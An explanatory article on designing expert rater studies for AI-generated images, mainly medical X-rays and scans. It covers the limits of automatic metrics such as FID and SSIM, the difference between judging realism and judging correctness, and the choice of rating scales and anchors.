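# Expert rating of AI-generated images: choosing raters, blinding them and scoring their judgements

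## Why some generated images need expert raters

In expert rating of AI-generated images, people with professional training, such as radiologists, pathologists, medical illustrators or engineers, judge the images under controlled conditions. Researchers use this method when an image may contain errors that an untrained viewer would miss and that no software reliably measures. Most of the published work comes from medicine, where developers generate X-rays and scans to add to scarce training data for diagnostic software, to teach, and to share data without compromising patients' privacy.

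A generated chest X-ray can look good to a layperson even though a radiologist would see that it doesn't show the intended condition. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, for example, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung shrinks away from the wall. On an X-ray, the edge of the shrunken lung appears as a fine line with no lung markings beyond it. *RoentGen* (2022), which introduced a chest X-ray generator built on the image model Stable Diffusion, includes a synthetic example with this line in place. But a generator can also produce an image with crisp ribs and a convincing heart shadow in which the line is missing, runs where no lung edge could be, or has blood vessels continuing past it.

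Pneumothorax does seem hard to generate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, mixed 320 real X-rays with 1,280 synthetic ones from two general-purpose image models and asked four radiologists to tell them apart. The radiologists recognized synthetic pneumothorax images as synthetic 55% of the time, against 39% to 45% for pneumonia, enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs. Wang and colleagues suspect the fine pleural lines are the reason. They did not ask the radiologists whether each image showed its disease correctly, so nobody knows how many of the synthetic images that passed as real were medically wrong.

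*Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (Schuit, Parra and Besa, 2025) tested images from two kinds of generator: a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns in competition with a second network that sorts real images from fakes, and a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. Three radiologists, two of them still residents, looked at pairs of one real and one synthetic X-ray and tried to pick the synthetic one. They declined to choose in about four pairs out of ten and were right in 50.4% of the rest, about what guessing would produce. They then judged whether single images matched their labels. When the label was lung opacity, a hazy patch that can signal infection, they saw the finding in 42% of the real images, 27% of the diffusion images and 7% of the GAN images. The low figure for real images probably reflects the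 display, which was only 256 pixels across and lacked the contrast controls that radiologists use at work. The further drop for synthetic images is due to the generators, whose images passed as real but often lacked the requested finding.

### How software scores generated images

Developers mostly rely on automatic metrics, which software computes from the images without human judgement. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 medical studies, of which 101 reported an automatic metric and 50 used human readers.

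The commonest is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a whole set of synthetic images with a whole set of real ones. Software passes every image through Inception-v3, a neural network that learned to sort everyday photographs into the categories of a collection called ImageNet, and keeps the 2,048 numbers ("features") that the network produces just before its final classification. It then treats each set of features as a Gaussian cloud with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and computes the distance between the real cloud (r) and the synthetic one (s):

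$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_s\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_s-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_s)^{1/2}\right)$$

The squared distance between the means grows when synthetic images differ from real ones on average, for instance because they are too smooth. The trace term (Tr, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) compares how the features vary and how they vary together. It grows when a generator keeps producing near-copies of the same chest, even if their average features match those of real images. A lower FID is better, and a score of zero indicates that the means and covariances are equal. Because the formula uses only statistics for whole sets of images, an FID cannot show which image is wrong.

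FID depends on what Inception-v3 learned to distinguish. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) matched the mix of ImageNet categories that the network assigned to synthetic images with the mix for real ones. FID fell substantially, although the images did not improve. They also describe a generator whose FID was comparable to a rival's even though people rated its images worse. Liu, Wolfe and colleagues (2023) point out in *Observer-study-based approaches to quantitatively evaluate the realism of synthetic medical images* that it is unclear whether a network trained on photographs generalises to medical images at all.

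*RoentGen* illustrates how much the choice of network matters. Its developers computed the distance for their best model with three feature extractors and got 3.6 from a network trained on chest X-rays, 54.9 from Inception-v3 and 2.6 from CLIP, a network trained on photographs with captions. The scales differ, so the spread alone proves little. It is more worrying that two of the distances moved in opposite directions during training. Between 1,000 and 60,000 steps, the X-ray network's distance improved from 6.0 to 3.6 while CLIP's worsened from 2.1 to 2.6. When the developers inspected the images themselves, their judgement matched the X-ray network's result.

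Sample size also distorts FID. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about two million distinct entries, and a few hundred images are too few to estimate them reliably, so two small sets from the same source look different. Wang and colleagues split their 320 real X-rays at random into halves and got an average FID of about 43 between the halves. Their best synthetic set scored 53 when they pooled all four diseases, but 85 to 100 when they scored each disease separately with 80 images. Much of that rise may come from the smaller sets. The bias also varies between generators, which, according to *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023), limits comparisons on sets of 50,000 images or fewer. Few expert studies have close to that many. Anyone who reports FID on a small set should at least use sets of equal size throughout and report the FID between real sets alongside it.

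*TRIG* (2026) cites work in which careless resizing and file compression changed the score, and *M3-Score* (2026) notes that Inception features often violate the Gaussian assumption.

### What researchers have proposed in place of FID

Some replacements for the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measure the distance between image sets differently. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) keeps FID's Inception features but does not model them as Gaussian distributions. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar images are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets, and its estimate has no sample-size bias. CMMD applies the same measure to CLIP features.

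Others keep the Fréchet distance and change the features. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) compared features from several networks with how often people mistook synthetic images for real. With Inception features, GANs scored better than diffusion models that people found more convincing. Features from DINOv2, a network that learned from a large and varied image collection without labels, tracked human errors much better. Current papers often report several of these scores together, as *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) does with FID, KID, CMMD and a DINOv2 distance. That paper also notes that one of the generators it tests works in a space built on DINOv2 features, so a DINOv2 distance is hardly an independent check on that generator.

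Specialist fields have begun building their own versions of Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). *Fréchet Denoised Distance* (2024) is meant to assess the plausibility of generated designs. *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) uses features from Rad-DINO, a network trained on X-rays, alongside the usual ones. Its largest model reached a standard FID of 4.25. *RoentGen* and its successor had reported 96.1 and 76.8, but on different test sets.

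Better features reduce the problem but don't remove it. *M3-Score* points out that CLIP was trained on natural images, and *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* says that DINOv2 only partly fixes the mismatch between domains. The choice of network can also reverse a conclusion. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) added diseases to real X-rays and tested whether the edited image or a real follow-up X-ray of the same patient was closer to the original. The edited image was closer when they used CLIP features, but the follow-up was closer when they used Inception features.

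### Scores for single images

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares one image with one reference. Software slides a small window over both and computes, at each position,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

where μ is the average brightness in the window, σ² its variance and σ with two subscripts the covariance between the images; the small constants c keep the fraction stable. The average over all windows is the score, and identical images get 1. The catch is the reference. An image made from a text prompt has none, because no correct original exists. Wang and colleagues had one for the images they made by feeding a healthy patient's X-ray to the model and asking it to add a disease, so they measured SSIM against the healthy X-ray. That is a fair measure of how much anatomy survived the edit, which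 is how they used it. As a measure of disease it would be perverse, since a model that returned the healthy X-ray untouched would score a perfect 1.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) also needs a reference image. It passes both images through a neural network, compares their features at several layers and positions, and adds up the differences using weights fitted to people's judgements of which image patches look alike. A lower score means the images are more similar. Because LPIPS compares features rather than pixels, it is less sensitive than SSIM to slight shifts. But the networks were usually trained on photographs, and the people whose judgements set the weights were comparing everyday image patches, so they had no reason to consider clinical details such as a pleural line.

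Text-image matching scores don't need a reference. CLIP converts an image and a text into two lists of numbers in the same space, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. This works tolerably when the prompt describes what should be visible, but professional requests often don't. In *MMMG*, a benchmark of diagrams and other explanatory images, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a request to illustrate a neuron and how a signal travels along it. A correct drawing needs dendrites, a myelin sheath and nodes of Ranvier in the right relation to each other, but the prompt mentions none of these. They call CLIP-based checks unreliable for such prompts.

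Small errors barely change nearly all of these scores, because a small area contributes little to a score for the whole image. Suppose a pleural line 300 pixels long and 2 wide is missing from an image 512 pixels square. If SSIM is calculated with windows 11 pixels across, the missing line affects about 1.4% of window positions. If SSIM at those positions fell from 1 to 0.5, the image's score would fall by only 0.007. Wang and colleagues' two models differed by 0.067, nearly ten times as much, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with disease. Pneumothorax had the lowest FID of their four diseases for both models and both ways of prompting, yet radiologists recognised its images as fake most often.

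### Crowd preference, lay detection and expert judgement

Human evidence comes in kinds that answer different questions, and studies sometimes present one as if it were another.

Crowd preference shows which image ordinary viewers like better or think is closer to a prompt. It is the right evidence when the goal is to please ordinary viewers, as with a poster or a decorative illustration, but it is poor evidence of accuracy. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education*, a review, reports a study by Temsah and colleagues of 110 pictures of normal and malformed hearts from the image model DALL-E 3. Reviewers in that study found 80.8% of the pictures anatomically incorrect or fabricated, although AI-generated images usually look appealing.

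Lay detection measures how often untrained people can tell synthetic images from real ones. It is enough when the concern is whether the public would be fooled, for example by a fake news photograph. It is misleading for specialist images, because lay raters miss errors that a professional would notice and mistake unfamiliar but genuine features for faults. Even the two less experienced radiologists in the study by Schuit and colleagues called real X-rays synthetic because they did not recognise pacemakers, clips and other devices.

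Experts know what an image ought to show. Liu and colleagues argue that physicians who read scans daily are best placed to notice minute differences. Yet an expert who answers only "real or synthetic?" gives much the same kind of evidence as a layperson, despite noticing more. In *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers*, three lung specialists performed near chance at telling real X-rays from synthetic ones. This is strong evidence that the images were realistic, but it leaves open whether each one showed the requested disease. Bhattacharya, Pablo Garcia Camargo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical plausibility of generative AI-Synthesized imaging*, had radiologists score anatomy, pathology and image quality separately, and found that standard generators often produced plausible-looking images with incorrect anatomy or disease.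 As generators improve, experts will be most useful for judging correctness.

### Deciding whether a study needs experts

The first step in choosing raters is to write down the error that would make an image unfit for its purpose. Software should check for that error if it can do so directly, as it can for spelling in a label or for fidelity to an original when one exists. Lay raters are suitable if they could spot the error with a page of instructions, such as a hand with the wrong number of fingers. Experts are necessary when people can't see the error without training, software can't check for it, and its presence would change someone's decision.

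If it is unclear whether a study needs expert raters, a small trial with planted errors can settle it. A specialist takes a few dozen correct images and introduces the kind of error that matters into half of them, for example by erasing the pleural line. If the proposed metric or a handful of lay raters can separate the altered images from the rest, the full study can probably do without experts. For a score such as FID, the trial needs thousands of images because of the sample-size requirements described above, so software has to introduce the errors.

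Automatic metrics are also enough for much of the work before a study. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) calls them a reproducible baseline, often indispensable when large human studies are impractical. Training on X-rays cut the distances for the Stable Diffusion model behind *RoentGen* from 47.7, 275.0 and 52.7 on the three feature extractors to 3.6, 54.9 and 2.6. Asking experts to confirm gaps that large, or to pick among dozens of near-identical training checkpoints, would waste their time. Their time is better spent on the two or three final candidates, where the metrics disagree or the remaining errors take professional knowledge to spot. If the images will be used only to train a classifier, the most direct test is to train it and measure its accuracy on real images.

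### Terms and order of work

The vocabulary of these studies varies between fields. The terms below have one meaning throughout.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Synthetic image, real image | A synthetic image comes from a generative model; a real one comes from a camera, a scanner or a person's hand |
| Source | Where an image came from: real or synthetic and, if synthetic, which model and settings |
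| Rater | A person who judges images in the study; medical papers say "reader" or "observer" |
| Blinding | Keeping from raters any information that could sway them, above all the source of each image |
| Real-or-synthetic test | A task in which raters say whether each image is real or synthetic, also known as a visual Turing test |
| Paired forced choice | A task in which the rater sees two images and must pick one, for example the synthetic one or the better one |
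| Anchor | The description or example image that fixes what a point on a rating scale means |
| Sensitivity, specificity | The share of synthetic images that raters call synthetic; the share of real images that they call real |
| d′ (d-prime) | How well a rater separates real from synthetic images, apart from any leaning towards one answer |
| Criterion | How much evidence a rater needs before saying "synthetic" |
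| Kappa | Agreement between raters on categories, corrected for the agreement that chance would produce |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | The share of variation in scores that comes from the images and not from the raters or noise |
| Equivalence margin | The largest difference, fixed in advance, that would still count as no difference that matters |
| AI judge | A model that reads images and scores or compares them on instruction, in place of a person |

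A study then runs in roughly this order:

1. State the decision that the study will inform, and check that it needs experts.
2. Define what the experts will judge, keeping realism apart from correctness.
3. Choose the task and the scale, and write the anchors.
4. Choose the images, work out how many images and raters the question requires, and fix the analysis and any equivalence margin in writing.
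5. Recruit the raters and train them on images that the study will not use.
6. Remove clues to each image's source and shuffle the order.
7. Pilot the whole procedure with one or two people, and repair what confuses them.
8. Collect the ratings, showing some images twice to see whether raters agree with themselves.
9. Analyse the scores, the real-or-synthetic answers and the agreement between raters.
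10. Compare the ratings with automatic metrics or an AI judge, if the study aims to replace experts later.
11. Report the design, the images and the individual ratings fully enough for someone else to check them.

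## Deciding what the experts should judge

Researchers can ask experts to judge an AI-generated image's source, appearance, accuracy, fit to the request, usefulness or rank against another image. A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence about the others.

| Question to the rater | What the answers support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this image real or synthetic? | Whether these raters can detect this generator's images | Whether the content is right. Even raters who do no better than guessing may have missed differences between the two sets |
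| Does it look real? | Whether its texture, contrast and general appearance would strike a professional as odd | Whether the details are right |
| Is it anatomically or technically correct? | Whether it shows something that could exist or work | Whether it is what the user asked for |
| Does it match the request? | Whether it can carry its label, for example as training data | Whether the rest of the image is right |
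| Can a professional do the task with it? | Whether it is fit for that task | Whether it is fit for any other |
| Which of these two is better? | Which generator or version to choose | Whether either is good enough |

Careless wording can turn one of these questions into another. In *AURAD* (2025), which presents a generator of radiology images, three radiologists gave a "realism rating" on a five-option scale from "definitely synthesized" to "definitely real", so they were guessing each image's source and stating their confidence. A radiologist who found an image suspiciously clean would score it low, even if it was correct. The radiologists also rated whether outlines of diseased areas helped with diagnosis. A separate network trained on synthetic images drew those outlines, so these ratings concern the network rather than the images.

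Experts can give real and synthetic images similar quality scores and still be able to tell some of them apart. In *SurgRFO* (2026), which covers X-rays of objects left behind in surgery, the two radiologists' quality scores for real and synthetic images did not differ significantly, but both could partly tell which images were synthetic when asked outright.

Asking experts which image they prefer does not show why they prefer it. *CRAFT* (2026) had two doctors rank synthetic chest X-rays from several generators in each of 100 cases, weighing clinical plausibility, agreement with the diagnosis, anatomical realism and overall quality together. The ranking shows which generator they preferred, but not whether they preferred it because its images showed the disease correctly or because they were sharper. With about the same effort, the doctors could have ranked 50 cases twice, once for agreement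 with the diagnosis and once for the other criteria.

### How the answers come apart

The radiologists who could not reliably pick out synthetic X-rays for Schuit and colleagues also judged whether images showed atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. When the prompt to the diffusion model was "Atelectasis", they saw it in 92% of the images, against 48% of real X-rays with that label. But when the prompt was "No Atelectasis", they still saw it in 78% of the images, against 37% of real X-rays without that label. Schuit and colleagues tried only one style of prompt, so better wording might help. A study that showed raters only the images meant to contain the disease would have missed the problem, so anyone who tests whether images match their labels also needs images that should lack the finding.

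The mismatch matters most when developers use synthetic images as training data. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classifier-Derived Guidance for Diffusion-Based Medical Dataset Distillation*, warn that a generator may produce images that don't belong to the requested class. If developers keep the requested label, they train the next classifier on mislabelled images.

A more plausible image can also be more dangerous. In *Technically Plausible but Clinically Misleading?*, Maglalang Israel, Gedde and Fernandez-Quilez (2026) showed a radiologist 50 pairs of synthetic prostate MRI scans. One scan in each pair came from a model given the patient's age and level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer; the other came from a model without that information. The radiologist, who saw the age and PSA level but did not know how either scan was made, found the personalised scan more plausible in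 76% of pairs. In 36% of pairs, though, the radiologist also rated it as more likely to mislead. In written comments, the radiologist mentioned small features that looked like real findings, although age and PSA cannot reveal where a tumour is. The percentages won't generalise from a single radiologist, but the design is worth copying because the researchers would have reported a clear advantage for personalisation if they had asked only about plausibility.

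An image can also be useful without fooling anyone. In *Recognition of Genetic Conditions After Learning With Images*, Waikel, Othman and colleagues (2024) taught trainee paediatricians to recognise Kabuki syndrome, a rare genetic condition with characteristic facial features. All the trainees read a description. Some also saw five photographs of patients, and others saw five strips in which a synthetic face changes gradually between affected and unaffected. Trainees with only the text recognised the syndrome in 48.5% of test images that showed it, those with photographs in 60.3% and those with strips in 59.6%. For the better-known Noonan syndrome, the strips brought a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. The trainees knew which teaching images were synthetic, and this seems to have affected their opinions. Of those who saw Kabuki photographs, 96% found them useful, compared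 with 74% of those who saw strips. An opinion survey alone would therefore have underestimated how well the strips worked. Clinicians had picked the most characteristic synthetic faces by hand, so the result does not apply to unselected output from the generator.

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Generative adversarial networks synthetic optical coherence tomography images as an education tool*, also measured learning directly. They randomly assigned 40 medical students and trainee eye doctors to half an hour of lessons with either real or synthetic retinal scans. A week later the two groups averaged 93.2 and 92.3 points on a test. This is good evidence that synthetic scans can teach, but weaker evidence that they teach as well as real ones, because both groups scored near the top of the scale and the researchers chose the sample size to detect improvement after training, not a difference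 between groups.

Sometimes the intended use suggests a question that fits none of the standard forms. The EndoStyle software converts endoscopy images to the visual style of another recording. In *Gastrointestinal endoscopic image style transfer using EndoStyle*, 22 endoscopists watched a video sequence and picked the still images that seemed to come from the same examination. They picked 86.5% of the converted images, 88.8% of the frames that did come from it and 12.3% of the frames from other examinations. The two sets of genuine frames make the result easy to interpret because they show how often the endoscopists accept true and false matches.

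### Testing diagnostic content in X-rays and ultrasound

Myong, Yoon and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to go beyond the real-or-synthetic test in *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*. Their GAN turned normal chest X-rays into ones with an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a lung mass. Five radiologists from three hospitals first tried to tell 55 synthetic images from 48 real ones, without a time limit and without knowing the proportions. They were right 66.2% of the time.

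Myong and colleagues stress that the radiologists' sensitivity was not significantly better than guessing. They report it as both 53.5% and 57.8%, and the radiologists' individual results support the higher figure. Those results also imply that the radiologists called only about 24% of the real images synthetic, so they could partly tell real images from synthetic ones.

The radiologists then classified 103 real and 103 synthetic X-rays as one of the three diseases or as normal. They agreed with the labels more often on the synthetic images:

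| Finding | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 48.3% | 83.5% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 61.3% | 80.8% |
| Lung mass | 38.5% | 25.3% |
| No finding | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| Average | 58.6% | 73.7% |

Myong and colleagues suggest that the GAN reinforces large, distinctive features because those help its images pass as real. Wrong labels may also have lowered the scores for real images, since software had labelled several of the public collections they used. The average conceals that radiologists identified synthetic lung masses about as often as they would have by picking one of the four answers at random. Myong and colleagues conclude that the images contain adequate clinical information, which is fair for the two large findings but not for masses.

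Xu, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Breast Ultrasound Images*, split their evaluation into three stages. In the first, three trainee and three senior radiologists labelled 500 real and 500 synthetic ultrasound images as real or synthetic. Xu and colleagues scored each rater by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). For yes-or-no answers like these, it equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, and guessing gives 0.5. Five raters scored between 0.55 and 0.63, and one senior radiologist reached 0.77. (Xu and colleagues count real images as the positives, so what they call sensitivity is specificity in the sense defined above.)

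Two weeks later the same raters saw only the lesions, cropped from the same images and in a new order. Three of the six did significantly worse, including the best, who fell to 0.72. The tissue around the lesions had apparently helped them recognise some synthetic images. This suggests where a developer could look for faults. It doesn't prove that the generator draws lesions better than their surroundings, since cropping also removes context that radiologists rely on to judge a lesion.

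Neither stage could show whether a lesion looked as suspicious as the researchers had requested. For the third stage, three other senior radiologists rated 200 real and 200 synthetic images with BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast lesions, to separate category 3, which does not call for a biopsy, from categories 4 and 5, which do. Their AUCs were 0.74, 0.71 and 0.94 on real images and 0.78, 0.80 and 0.98 on synthetic ones. The difference was statistically significant for the second and third radiologists.

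These scores depend on the answer key. A pathologist can't confirm what a synthetic lesion is, because there is no patient to biopsy, so Xu and colleagues took the category they had requested as the right answer. For real images, they used the category that radiologists had assigned. The third stage therefore tests whether experts recognise the requested category in the generated image. *When expertise fails*, a study of synthetic images of the skin condition vitiligo, notes that the field lacks standard benchmarks for biological validity as opposed to visual plausibility, so for now each team has to build its own answer key.

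In both studies, experts on average found synthetic images easier to classify than real ones. This should not be counted as a strength, because the most likely explanation is that the generators produce typical cases and few borderline ones. Such images may suit a beginner's first lesson, but a student or classifier that learns only from them will be unprepared for the ambiguous cases that make the work difficult.

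### CEMIS, a protocol in five stages

In *Clinical Evaluation of Medical Image Synthesis*, Gatoula, Diamantis and colleagues (2024) propose a protocol, CEMIS, in which the same raters answer most of these questions. They tried it on images from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a pill-sized camera that photographs the gut. Ten specialists with 5 to 27 years of experience judged images of healthy and inflamed bowel, and all ten completed every stage.

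In the first stage they saw 50 images one at a time, half of them real and half from a generator called TIDE-II. They answered five questions about each:

1. Is the image real or fake?
2. How difficult was that decision?
3. What was the reason for it: colour, texture, artefacts or bowel contents, unrealistic anatomy, or the appearance of the findings?
4. Is the bowel normal or abnormal, and if abnormal, does it show an erosion, redness, an ulcer or something else?
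5. How acceptable is the image's quality?

The specialists recognised 70% of the synthetic images and 65% of the real ones. A more serious weakness appeared in the fourth question, where they judged 84% of the real images with lesions abnormal but only 59% of the synthetic ones.

The second and third stages repeat the five questions on 50 synthetic images and 50 real ones respectively, without telling the raters that each set was of one kind. The specialists now recognised only 47% of the synthetic images, although the generator was the same. The images were different, and the raters may also have judged differently without real images for comparison. The all-real set provides a baseline for the specialists' complaints. They reported unrealistic anatomy in 18% of the synthetic images in the second stage, but also in 11% of the real images in the third, so the 18% should not be read as the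 generator's error rate.

In the fourth stage, raters see a real and a synthetic image side by side, knowing there is one of each, and pick the real one. The specialists were right 67% of the time. They also diagnosed each image, and recognised lesions about equally often in real images (67%) and synthetic ones (69%). The gap from the first stage had closed, mainly because the score for real images had dropped. The first stage had only about a dozen images with lesions from each source, so chance may explain much of the change.

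In the fifth stage, the specialists judged groups of images instead of single images. Gatoula and colleagues arranged 600 images into 60 groups of ten, half of them real and half from six generators, and the specialists rated each group's diversity and realism. The specialists mostly called the real groups realistic and the TIDE-II groups moderately realistic.

CEMIS is a good template, with two reservations. Raters state whether an image is fake before they rate its quality, and someone who has just called an image fake may mark it down for that reason. Asking the clinical questions first and the question about source last would be safer. The protocol also treats anatomy only as a reason for the real-or-fake decision, so a study in which anatomical errors matter should add a question about them.

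### Lack of variety and copied images

Ratings of single images cannot reveal a lack of variety. A generator that endlessly repeats one excellent image would get excellent ratings. Even an attentive rater can easily miss less extreme repetition. If a generator can produce only 1,000 distinct images, all equally likely, a random sample of 25 has about a three-in-four chance of containing no repeats. With groups of ten, as in CEMIS, fewer than one group in twenty would contain a repeat. Such groups can show that a generator's images all look alike, but software has to search the full output for near-duplicates. Experts can then check whether the set covers the forms that matter, such as small and large ulcers.

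Diversity scores need groups of real images for comparison and a realism score beside them, because more variety is not always better. The specialists in the capsule study mostly rated the real groups "not diverse" and the TIDE-II groups "slightly diverse". Another generator, CycleGAN, stood out for its diversity, but the specialists rated none of its image groups "realistic".

Copied training images are a harder problem, because a copy would pass nearly every test in this section. It is more or less a real image of a patient, so it looks real and its anatomy is plausible. Raters who have never seen the training images cannot recognise the copy, which inflates the generator's scores. Copying also exposes private data.

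Xu and colleagues checked for copies separately. They took 500 synthetic images at random, used CLIP to find the most similar training image for each, and had a radiologist compare the pairs. The radiologist judged none of the pairs identical, which is reassuring but not conclusive. Even if the search could catch every copy, finding none in 500 is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6%, or 600 copies in 100,000 images. CLIP was trained on photographs, so it may have missed the closest match. The radiologist also looked only for whole images that appeared identical, and so could have missed a copied lesion in new surroundings.

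### From intended use to a list of questions

The same reasoning applies outside medicine. Suppose a manual for replacing the seal in a water pump will include synthetic exploded views, which are drawings that show the parts separated along the line of assembly. A technician will use them to identify the parts and reassemble them in the right order and orientation. A drawing that omits a washer or shows the seal facing backwards could lead to a leak, whereas slightly odd shading would do no harm.

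Software can check the spelling of the labels and compare the part numbers with the parts list. The remaining risks become questions for an engineer who knows the pump:

1. Does the drawing show every part on the list, and no others?
2. Are the parts in the order of assembly, and does each face the right way?
3. Could they fit together as drawn? Do the bolts line up with the holes, for example?
4. Does each label's line end at the part it names?
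5. Could any error cause a leak, damage or an injury?

The engineer's approval does not show that the drawing works as an instruction, because someone who already knows where the washer goes may not notice that the drawing is unclear about it. Technicians who have never opened this pump should test the drawing by replacing the seal, some with the synthetic drawing and some with an illustrator's, while an observer records their mistakes and how long they take.

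The engineer should also look at all the drawings in sequence, because the pump must look the same on every page of a manual, whereas variety is desirable in a collection of endoscopy images.

The manufacturer doesn't need to ask whether the drawings look human-made unless it has another reason to care. A preference question can wait until two versions have passed the engineer's check. It can then help decide which layout technicians find easier to follow.

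## Choosing a rating scale and analysing the scores

The engineer who checks the pump drawings could answer yes or no to each question, score a drawing from 1 to 5, move a slider between 0 and 100, rank several versions or pick the better of two. The format affects how long each answer takes the engineer and what the researchers can conclude from it.

| Format | Information for the expert's time | Ease of use | Comparison across studies |
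|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no item | Little per answer, but an expert can answer several after one inspection | Easy if the item names one visible error | Good if the studies share wording and similar images |
| 5- or 7-point scale | More per answer, and useful for errors that vary in severity | Depends on the anchors | Fair with identical anchors, better if both studies include real images |
| 0–100 slider | The most per answer on paper, though small gaps between scores may be noise | Quick to move, hard to use consistently | Poor, because raters use the range differently |
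| Ranking | High for three to five images, since one ranking orders every pair | Tiring for longer sets | Poor, because a rank depends on the other images |
| Paired choice | Only which image won, but sensitive to small differences | Easiest | Poor unless the studies share a generator |

Paired choice has done well in experiments on picture quality. In *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment*, Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk (2012) compressed or sharpened ten photographs to different degrees. Untrained observers either rated the results on five-point scales or picked the better of two. Paired choice distinguished similar versions best, with a significantly larger effect size (the difference between two mean scores divided by their standard deviation) than either rating method. It was also faster. In half an hour, most observers could compare two versions of 170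 scenes by paired choice, but only 65 by rating single images. With eleven versions per scene, the figures were 31 and 20. The advantage shrinks because *n* versions make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the sorting procedure that Mantiuk and colleagues used to skip some pairs only partly offsets this increase.

Those timings won't apply to a radiologist. The observers needed only a few seconds to judge a photograph's general quality, whereas an expert may need most of a minute to read an X-ray. Suppose that reading an image takes 40 seconds and each answer takes 5. Choosing between two images then takes 85 seconds and yields one answer, while in 70 seconds the same expert could read one image and answer six yes/no questions about it. Paired choice is therefore more efficient for subtle differences that show at a glance, such as sharpness or layout, and a checklist is more efficient when inspection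 takes most of the time.

Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, object to comparisons for another reason. An image can win because its rival is poor, and results from different years can't be compared unless every study keeps using the same generators, which soon become outdated. They recommend rating each image separately, but accept that this is harder for raters and gives noisier scores.

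Raters can view images in pairs and still judge whether each is good enough. In *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images*, Neece, Smetana and Khazanovich (2026) generated pictures of road-work accidents for safety training. Their six reviewers were three construction professionals, including a safety engineer, and three civil engineering students with research experience in safety. Each reviewer saw two images that the same method had produced from the same accident report, and rated each one fully acceptable, acceptable with minor issues or unacceptable. Both images were acceptable in 70.1% of these assessments, one in 22.2% and neither in 7.8%. If the reviewers had only picked the better image, every pair would have had a winner, even when both images were unacceptable.

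### Anchors and the number of points

A good anchor describes something the rater can see. Otani and colleagues tested two versions of a form on crowd workers, who judged 100 real and 100 synthetic images with their captions. One version had stock labels for a five-point scale, and the other had more specific questions and labels. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The specific version raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.26 for how well the image matched its caption and from 0.18 to 0.39 for fidelity, though agreement was still low. The caption result is the fairer comparison, because the specific version also changed the fidelity question from how good the image was to whether it looked real or AI-generated.

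Otani and colleagues advise labelling every point of a scale, not just the ends, and scoring fidelity separately from the match with the text. Their fidelity question needs care in an expert study because it comes close to asking for the image's source and does not cover correctness.

The oldest guidance is a recommendation on rating television picture quality, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, first issued in 1974. The current edition, *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), usually called BT.500, has a five-point quality scale from "excellent" to "bad" and a five-point impairment scale from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". For comparing pairs of images, it has a seven-point scale from "much worse" to "much better", with "the same" in the middle. These scales suit television but don't measure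 accuracy. A crisp chest X-ray that lacks the pleural line it should show would count as "excellent", and its fault as "imperceptible".

The procedures are more useful than the labels. ITU warns that scores depend on what else the raters see. In tests at four laboratories, an image could score lower when most of the others had mild flaws than when most had severe ones. Raters should therefore see the full range of quality, either in examples that the researchers point out as the best and worst or in unmarked images spread through the session. ITU also says that most scores have no absolute meaning, so if one generator averages 4.1 in one study and another averages 3.8 in a different study, that is not evidence that the first is better.

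Including unmarked real images among the generated ones makes scores easier to interpret. ITU's companion recommendation for video, P.910, includes a similar method called hidden reference. According to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, raters score the original footage without knowing it is the original, and analysts subtract that score from the scores of the processed versions. Researchers testing an image generator can likewise report the gap between real and generated images. If real X-rays average 3.9 and synthetic ones 3.6 on the same form, the difference of 0.3 is more informative than the 3.6 alone. ITU approved a new edition of P.910, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2026), in July. Only registered users can download it for now, but the 2023 edition it replaced is free.

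Rating images one at a time is an imprecise way to compare similar generators. According to the video software company Fora Soft, P.910 reports that a panel of 24 raters who see no reference can rarely separate mean scores less than about half a point apart.

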